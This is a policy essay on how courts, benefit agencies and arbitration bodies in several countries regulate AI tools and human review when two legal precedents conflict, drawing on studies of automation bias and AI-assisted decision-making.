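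In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a stricter policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. Judges may not use AI tools to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment, so a district judge would have to choose between two conflicting cases personally. Courts must keep a record of every use of AI, including the tool and how a person checked its output. If an approved research tool had found only one of the cases, an appeal court could at least see from the record where to look for the mistake.

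Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, suggested a finer division in an October 2026 speech. According to the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he thinks the case for AI is strongest when it gathers information, weaker when it analyses material or proposes outcomes, and weakest when it writes the judge's reasons. This division works well for a tool that finds a page in a long file but less well for conflicting authorities, because gathering them can settle the case before any analysis begins. Menon also listed "hidden institutional delegation" among the risks, a phrase that would fit a court that bought a search tool without asking which precedents it ranks first.

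### Decisions that seriously affect a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards for their rights and interests.

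Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so an agency in an EU country could let a program refuse the late claim only under one of the exceptions. In practice, that means a law such as section 31a of Germany's Social Code. Without such a law, an official would have to take part in the decision. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, token involvement doesn't count, and the official needs the authority and competence to change the result.

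The word "solely" makes it possible to avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the program recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company replied that its method was a trade secret and that the lender had made the decision.

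The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say that it had not decided anything, the lender could say that it did not know how the score worked, and the applicant would have been unable to get an explanation from either.

The same reasoning could apply to the late claim. Suppose a company's model reads each file and recommends an outcome, here "refuse, following Case 2", and officials nearly always adopt it. The recommendation would probably count as the decision, even though an official signed the letter. The agency would then need a law authorising automated refusals. SCHUFA and the lender were separate businesses, so it is less certain how a court would treat a recommendation and a signature produced inside one agency.

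A weakness of this approach is that nobody knows how much influence counts as "strongly". Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who thinks the judgment may weaken protection, because it is easy to establish whether a person took part in a decision but hard to prove how much the output influenced her. A claimant would need evidence, held by the agency, of how often officials depart from the recommendation.

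In 2025 the Court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. To give the late claimant a useful explanation, the agency would have to say that the system treats a delay of over a year as decisive even when the agency caused it. It is less clear whether the agency must also name the judgment behind that principle.

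Article 22 also applies only to decisions about individuals. Suppose an agency asks a language model whether Case 1 or Case 2 states the law, without mentioning any claimant. The model answers "Case 2", and a manager copies this into the staff manual. For the next five years, officials read every late claim carefully and refuse it because of the manual. Article 22 does not cover the model's answer, because it was not a decision about an individual, even though it settled the legal question that decided all of those claims.

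In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. Under its draft, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would mostly help banks and insurers. A benefits agency does not decide claims under a contract, so it would still need a law authorizing automated decisions.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces its version of the general restriction with safeguards. A significant decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and whoever assesses this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Such decisions are generally lawful if the organisation informs the person, lets her respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention. Stricter rules apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, including health data. A program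 could therefore decide the new claim on its own more easily than the claim in Case 2, where the claimant was ill.

In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the minister's decisions on many benefits. The Act gives the program the legal authorisation that language models usually lack, and it does not exclude cases in which the law is doubtful. The section makes an officer responsible for the computer's operation, but it does not assign anyone the task of choosing between two conflicting judgments.

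### Rules for cases that disagree

China's Supreme People's Court has gone furthest in regulating how judges search for earlier cases. Chinese courts do not treat most judgments as binding, but the Court wants similar cases to end in similar ways. In July 2020 it issued guiding opinions that define a similar case as one whose judgment has taken effect and which resembles the pending case in its basic facts, disputed issues and questions of law. Judges must search for such cases in several situations, including when the law has no clear or uniform rule on the question.

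The opinions set an order for the search:

1. Guiding cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and publishes as models.
2. The Court's other model cases and its own judgments.
3. Model cases and judgments from the high court of the province.
4. Judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court.

A judge who finds a guiding case must refer to it, unless it conflicts with a newer law or judicial interpretation or a newer guiding case has replaced it. The judge may consult other similar cases but doesn't have to. This rule ranks authorities and makes an exception for those that are no longer current, much like the steps in Di Florio and colleagues' model.

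Under the opinions, when the cases disagree, the court may consider the level of the courts that decided them, the dates of the judgments, whether an adjudication committee (a standing group of a court's senior judges) discussed the case, and other factors. It then resolves the disagreement through a separate procedure that the Supreme People's Court set up in 2019. Under that procedure, the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee resolves conflicts among that court's own judgments.

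Suppose Case 1 and Case 2 were both judgments of a provincial high court. They would have equal rank, so a judge would look at their dates and at whether the committee had discussed either case. The opinions do not weight these factors or specify which prevails if the committee discussed only the older judgment. A program could list the factors for each case, but people would have to choose, and the disagreement might go to a more senior body before the claimant got an answer. This process is slower than the Eighth Circuit's rule that the earlier decision controls, but the people who settle the question can give reasons and settle it for later claimants too.

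The procedure starts only if somebody finds both cases, and the order of the search makes this less likely. Outside the guiding cases, judges should give priority to judgments from the last three years, and they may stop once they find a similar case at a higher level of the list. If Case 1 is eight years old and Case 2 is from last year, a judge who follows these instructions may find Case 2, stop, and never learn of the conflict. The opinions make the judge handling the case responsible for the accuracy of the search, but an accurate search can still miss a case that the rules did not require her to look for.

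In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued a separate opinion on AI that limits it to assistance, however advanced the technology becomes. AI may not decide in the judge's place, its results are only for reference, and the judge is responsible for the judgment. Users may also decline an AI system's help or stop using it at any time. Under this opinion, a judge must choose between the two cases or refer the conflict upwards.

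The same opinion encourages courts to use AI to supervise judges, including systems that warn when a judgment deviates from similar cases. These systems leave the decision to the judge, but they can discourage her from choosing one of two conflicting answers. If most of the cases in the database resemble Case 2, a judge who follows Case 1 will trigger a warning and may have to justify herself to a superior, while one who follows Case 2 will not.

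### Arbitration by agreement

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of arbitration, makes the use of an AI arbitrator depend on the parties' consent. In November 2025 it launched one for construction disputes between two parties who agree to have their case decided on documents alone. AAA-ICDR (2025) announced that it had trained the system on past construction awards and expert-labelled examples, and planned to add other industries and higher-value claims. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA considers the tool "not suitable" at present for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts.

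The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) allow an AI to make "a preliminary decision" if both parties consent by choosing the process. A human arbitrator then reviews the decision, revises it as needed, validates it and finalises it. If the respondent refuses, the AAA refunds the claimant's $2,500 fee, and if the parties already have an arbitration agreement, the case goes through the ordinary process instead.

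A building dispute can raise the same difficulty as a benefits claim, though a benefits claim could not go to this arbitrator. Suppose a contract requires a builder to give notice of extra costs within 21 days. The builder gives notice after ten weeks because the owner's site manager wrongly said there was no hurry. Two decisions of the same state appeal court conflict on whether the builder can still recover the money.

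The case would proceed as follows:

1. Each side submits its position, evidence and legal authorities, and the AI summarises them.
2. The parties check the summaries and comment on them.
3. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The AAA replaces that person if a party objects on grounds such as bias.
4. The AI identifies the key issues and analyses them, and the arbitrator reviews this work.
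5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

The arbitrator therefore has to choose between the two decisions and has full power to do so, but the AI chooses first. The arbitrator reads its analysis and draft before signing, and the award is normally due within five working days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* confirms that the parties never see the analysis or the draft. If the draft gave a bad reason for following the decision that favours the owner, the builder could not object before the award, and might not recognise the reason afterwards if the arbitrator had reworded it.

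The parties' lawyers also help select the authorities. Under the rules, the AI and the arbitrator consider only the position, argument and evidence in the submissions. A natural reading of this excludes any decision that neither side cited. If the builder's lawyer missed the favourable decision, there would be no conflict to resolve, even if the arbitrator knew of that decision.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the division of labour between the AI and the human arbitrator in two ways that don't quite match. Its website says that only the arbitrator decides the case and that the AI is mainly a tool for analysis and summaries. Its rules, however, call the AI's output a decision. *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) described the human as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing that decision", and the AAA added "revising as needed" in February 2026. The earlier rules already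 allowed the arbitrator to rewrite the draft, so the addition changed the description of the arbitrator's role more than the arbitrator's powers.

Few results were available in 2026. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced an award as of March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA claims that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, citing early results without giving the number of cases. *The AI Arbitrator* repeats similar figures while stating that no award existed, so those figures could hardly have come from completed arbitrations. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives another AAA estimate, a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, which is a larger time saving for most cases.

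A party who thinks the arbitrator followed the wrong decision has little recourse. The arbitrator may correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors after the award but may not reconsider the merits. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that courts can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or was biased, but generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning. He doubted that even an invented citation would be enough for a court to set an award aside.

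Courts and legislatures also haven't settled how much of the choice an arbitrator may hand over to AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer asked a federal court in California to set aside an award because, he claimed, the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute. The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025 without ruling on the question. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. An arbitrator who rewrote the AI's draft would clearly comply with such a ban, but it is less clear whether one who skimmed the analysis of the two appeal decisions and signed the draft unchanged would.

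Federal law might limit a state ban, because Supreme Court precedent stops states from interfering with the basic features of arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 also tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. But it is also unclear whether federal law protects an award that no person signed. Amy Schmitz, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement would be questionable without human sign-off on the award.

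### Who would have to choose

| What the rule looks at | Example | Who chooses between the two authorities | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Section 35a, Germany | No particular person, if another law permits automation | How the agency picked the judgment its program follows |
| Role of the AI | English position statement | The judge | Whether the search found both judgments |
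| Effect on the person | Article 22 of the GDPR | An official with real influence, unless a law authorises automation | General policies that a model helped to write |
| Procedure for conflicts | Chinese guiding opinions | Judges, sometimes of a more senior body | Older judgments that the search never reached |
| Consent | AAA rules | The human arbitrator | The AI's earlier choice, and authorities neither party cited |

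Most of these rules apply mainly to the moment of decision. The English statement is the broadest because it protects the judge's analysis as well as the outcome. Only the Chinese opinions regulate the search, and they do not require anyone to show that it was complete.

Several of these rules can apply to a single claim. In Germany, an automated refusal of the late benefit claim would have to satisfy section 31a and Article 22, and from December 2027 the AI Act if the program counts as AI. The agency could avoid most of these requirements by putting an official in charge of each claim and giving her a search tool that lists recent judgments first. She would read the file, apply the only judgment on her screen, write her own reasons and sign. Although no program would have decided the claim, she would have had no reason to think there was a choice to make.

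A rule aimed at that problem would have to apply earlier. It could require the agency to record which authorities the tool returned and in what order, or to publish which of two conflicting judgments its staff and software follow. The US Social Security Administration already publishes something close to the second in its acquiescence rulings, which cover conflicts between the agency and a circuit court. These rulings apply whether an official or a computer decides the claim, so they don't depend on how the law distinguishes between the two.

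## Whether the human in charge really makes the choice

An official who reads a claim, writes reasons and signs them has approved a decision, but she has not chosen between Case 1 and Case 2 if her search tool showed her only one of them. To choose between two conflicting authorities, a person needs to:

- know that they conflict;
- see both lines of authority, not just the one behind the system's answer;
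- have the time and skill to assess them; and
- be free to depart from the system's answer.

Someone can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A senior judge with plenty of time cannot weigh a case that nobody showed her, and a benefits official may have both judgments but too little time to weigh them because she has ninety other files to finish that day.

Officials may lack the freedom to choose even when no computer is involved. Under guidance from the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the officials who decide claims must follow approved guidance and are not independent officers. If that guidance required them to follow Case 2, an official who refused the late benefit claim would be applying someone else's choice. The department could still answer for that choice, but checking the official's individual files would not reveal who made it or why.

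Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on a person to supervise government software. Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

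Public opinion is unlikely to force agencies to review an algorithm's recommendations carefully. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a person. The gap disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, though among Black liberals it only narrowed. Chen and colleagues call the danger of such minimal review "human-washing". An agency that wants its decisions to seem fair has little reason to pay for a more thorough review.

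### What federal judges use AI for

In December 2025, researchers emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, out of 1,738, to ask how they used AI at work. Of the 112 who replied, about 62% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*).

Legal research was the most common use of AI among judges (30.0%) and their staff (39.8%). According to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, fewer than 5% of judges used AI to inform or make decisions. This low figure is only partly reassuring, because AI research can also influence a decision, and a judge who did not do the research may not know that AI was involved.

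About a third of the judges let their staff use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Nearly half said their court administration had provided no training.

With 112 replies, the main percentages have a margin of error of about nine points either way. The larger uncertainty is that judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. Only six appeal judges replied, so the survey shows little about the courts that create and resolve most conflicts between precedents.

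A judge also cannot count on the tool to indicate when its answer may be wrong. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI systems 60 problems about Indian contract law, part of which the legislature had amended. Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence to 19 of them, Perplexity to nine and ChatGPT to four. Meta AI often applied the rule from before the amendment, while rating its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

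### When the system answers first

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when the available evidence contradicts it. Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgment towards the first number or answer a person sees. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals moved their sentences towards a random number, even when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice.

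Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is a far more seductive anchor because it looks like something a lawyer would write. This is a plausible opinion, but experiments with dice do not show how a draft affects a choice between two judgments. Recent experiments with teachers and doctors are more relevant because the advice was about the task itself.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score and had them set their own mark. PsyPost puts the sample at over 1,300 teachers in Greece. The researchers randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too generous, and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' marks were 22% further from the correct one if the score was labelled as an AI's than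 if it was labelled as a person's. The work and the score were the same in both cases, so the label caused the difference. In a benefits office, the closest equivalent to a harsh score is a wrongful refusal.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered medical questions with and without a language model. The model cited sources, and the doctors rated whether each one supported its answer. Doctors who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and doctors who were right resisted its wrong answer 64.6% of the time.

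| | No source rated as supporting | At least one source rated as supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctors resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

Citations may not have caused all of this difference, because a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to say that a source supported it. But the pattern is a serious warning for legal work, because in an open conflict the citation is genuine. If a model recommends refusing the late claim because of Case 2, an official who checks will find that Case 2 does support the refusal.

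People do not always defer to machines. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* covers experiments in which participants overrode an algorithm when evidence contradicted it, but followed it selectively when its advice matched ethnic stereotypes. An agency that counts how often its officials override the software would therefore learn little unless it also checked which claimants benefited.

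### When advice improves decisions

Judges deciding without AI are also an imperfect standard for comparison. The review *Man and machine* (2026) lists studies that found anchoring, hindsight bias and confirmation bias in judges and jurors, and extreme differences between judges who were randomly assigned asylum cases. Advice that people can check sometimes improves their decisions.

The clearest legal example comes from the main trial court in Los Angeles, whose staff receive as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments against people who have not answered a debt claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that court attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements. The court granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should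 have prevented any judgment. People had reviewed these cases without AI, so a heavy caseload alone can lead reviewers to approve requests without proper scrutiny.

The researchers built an assistant that assesses whether a case meets each requirement and links its answer to passages in the file. They trained 66 law students, randomly assigned them to work with or without it, and gave each 12 cases, with ten minutes per case. Per requirement, students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

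Students working without AI rejected 73% of the 11 cases with the most serious defects, and students using it rejected 82%, a difference of one case. The training, the checklist and the extra minutes may explain more of the difference between the students' results and the court's record than the AI assistant does.

Most of these requirements have an answer in the file, such as the date of the last payment, and a person can check a quoted date faster than she can find it. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning. The assistant saved less time on that task, and both groups found only half of the six defects. Choosing between Case 1 and Case 2 is more like tracing ownership than looking up a date.

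*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested reasoning with questions from the US law school admission test. Participants saw answers from a model that was right 60% of the time, along with different kinds of help.

| What came with the model's answer | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% |
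| An explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

People did better with the language model's explanations than the model did alone. In every hundred questions, they kept about 54 of its 60 correct answers and corrected 19 of its 40 mistakes. The explanations were the best form of help, but people still left the other 21 mistakes uncorrected. Showing the model's confidence did not help.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to test JudgeGPT, an assistant for judges built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani law. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 received the assistant and training in its use, 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course. Judges trained to use the assistant used it far more than those who received it with the general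 course. Districts where about a fifth of the judges had both the assistant and training in its use resolved 6.3% more cases than districts where no judges had both, and appeals per resolved case did not rise.

If those judges alone produced the increase, each must have resolved roughly 30% more cases. That is a large effect for a tool that the trained judges opened about sixty times in forty weeks, so the true effect may well be smaller. It is too early to know how often higher courts will reverse the decisions.

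In about a fifth of their requests, judges asked JudgeGPT to do substantive judicial work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order without much guidance. The specific training moved judges towards safer tasks, such as improving their own text. But JudgeGPT retrieves only ten passages for each question, chosen by keyword from more than 129,000 documents. All ten could come from one side of a conflict, and a missing precedent will not lead to an appeal unless a party finds it.

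Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports on a working paper that compared one judge's decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendations. The recommendations did not make the judge more accurate, and the algorithm alone did worse than people.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

An official can correct a system only if she could have done the work herself. Lord Sales and some of the judges in the federal survey fear that lawyers who delegate their work will lose this ability, and *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) raises the same concern. The fear is reasonable, but no one has yet measured such a loss in law. The Los Angeles study lasted only four hours, and the Pakistani researchers did not test how well judges worked after losing access to the assistant.

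Open conflicts make the problem worse because officials rarely meet them. Surden (2024), in *When (and How) Should Courts Use AI?*, observes that most constitutional questions in the lower US courts have fairly clear answers. If benefit claims are similar, an official learns to read judgments mainly on easy cases, which are the ones an agency will automate first. She would then have had little practice when Case 1 and Case 2 reached her. An agency could keep some easy claims for people to decide unaided, which would take more time but show whether their skills were declining.

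### A procedure for the late benefit claim

No agency is known to use the whole procedure below, but there is a published example of each step. Suppose that in the Upper Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals in Britain, one judge sitting alone decided Case 1 and another sitting alone decided Case 2.

1. **Detect the conflict.** The agency records the factors in each judgment on late claims. A program then applies the result model's test and finds that the two judgments force opposite results. For judgments that nobody has coded, the agency can use Demir's agreement gate, which sends a question to a person whenever two different models disagree.
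2. **Apply the declared ranking rules.** The program follows Di Florio and colleagues' method of elimination, using rules that the agency has published. Suppose these put a panel of three judges above a single judge, but do not rank one single judge above another. No higher court has overruled either case, so both remain.
3. **Stop.** The program does not draft a decision. The official refers the claim to a central team, as DWP guidance already allows officials to do when they doubt how the guidance applies.
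4. **Present the strongest case for each side.** As in Suttle and Lillis's trials, a model writes one argument for each party, and the program puts them in random order. Each argument links to passages in the judgments, like the explanations in the Los Angeles assistant. One relies on the warning in Case 1 and the other on the illness in Case 2. There is no recommendation, because wrong advice does more damage when people see it before they have formed their own view.
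5. **Have an authorised person choose and give reasons.** This follows the English judges' rule that AI may not displace legal analysis. A senior official might write that the agency caused the delay and should bear its cost, and explain why the difficulty of checking old claims, which favours Case 2, matters less. The claimant or the agency's critics can dispute that reasoning.
6. **Publish the choice.** The US Social Security Administration's acquiescence rulings are one model. Britain has another in DWP's *Advice for decision making* (2013), an online guide that the department updates with memos on new rulings. One memo from 2026 explains a tribunal decision about which version of a claimant's commitments counts as the most recent.

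Tribunals already do the last two steps. In the Upper Tribunal case *His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Secretary of State* (2023), which was about tax credits ending when someone claimed Universal Credit, Judge West had to decide whether a claimant had effectively withdrawn a claim. He followed a 2022 decision rather than one from 2021. The published summary names both, so an official who finds the older decision can learn that a judge has since preferred the newer one.

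### What referral costs

The claimant has to wait, perhaps without any income, while somebody decides. The agency could pay her in the meantime, but it might then have to recover the money after she has spent it.

The procedure also fails without warning if the program misses the conflict. Two models will not disagree if both receive the same search results and those results contain only Case 2. Using models from different developers would not solve this, but searching different databases might.

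Making the program more sensitive creates a different problem. Demir scores a method by adding its number of unnecessary reviews to *k* times its number of wrong citations, so one wrong citation counts as much as *k* unnecessary reviews. In his test, the agreement gate prevented nine wrong citations for every 9.7 unnecessary reviews it added, so it improves the score if *k* is more than about 1.1. Most people would accept a needless check to avoid a wrong refusal, so the gate looks clearly worth using.

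But the formula assumes that reviewers stay equally careful however many files they receive. Suppose an agency handles 20,000 late claims a year, and 400 of them depend on the conflict between Case 1 and Case 2. If the gate caught all 400 and also flagged 12.7% of the total unnecessarily, as in Demir's test, officials would receive 2,940 files, about one in seven with a real conflict. At 45 minutes each, these would take about 2,200 hours, more than one person's working year. A manager who cut the time to five minutes would turn the review back into a rubber stamp, and officials who had learned that most warnings were false might rush the files without being told to.

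The Los Angeles figures suggest how large such a shortfall can be. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours. The research assistants who reviewed cases for the study needed an average of 14 minutes per case. At that rate, 30,000 requests would take about 7,000 hours.

### Deciding the point once

The 400 claims in that example raise only one disputed point of law. If an authorised body settles it, officials no longer need to choose between Case 1 and Case 2 in each file, and a program can apply the answer to ordinary claims. The body can spend weeks on the question and still use far less time than 400 separate reviews would take. Claimants in the same position will also get the same result, which separate reviews could not guarantee even if every official were careful.

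One way to do this is a test case, in which the agency takes one claim to a tribunal or court and puts the others on hold. UK benefits guidance already provides for such holds when an appeal is pending in another case. Three judges of the Upper Tribunal can sit together on a difficult point, and in the tax credits case Judge West relied on such a panel's ruling on a different issue. A test case gives both sides a hearing before someone independent of the agency, but it can take years. The agency may also settle the claims it expects to lose and fight one with unattractive facts, so a tribunal should ask whether the chosen claim is typical.

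The agency could instead publish its own rule, announcing within weeks that officials and software will follow Case 1 when the agency's letter caused the delay. Because the agency is a party to these claims and has a financial interest in the answer, claimants need a right to challenge the rule before a tribunal that can decide the question for itself. Ministers or the legislature could also settle the point by changing the deadline.

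A mistaken ruling would affect every claimant, and even a sound one covers only the conflict it was written to resolve. If a telephone adviser rather than a letter misled a later claimant, somebody has to decide whether the ruling applies to her, and an official must be free to send the question back. The agency will also need a record of every claim in which it relied on Case 2, because it will have to reopen those refusals if the test case goes the other way.
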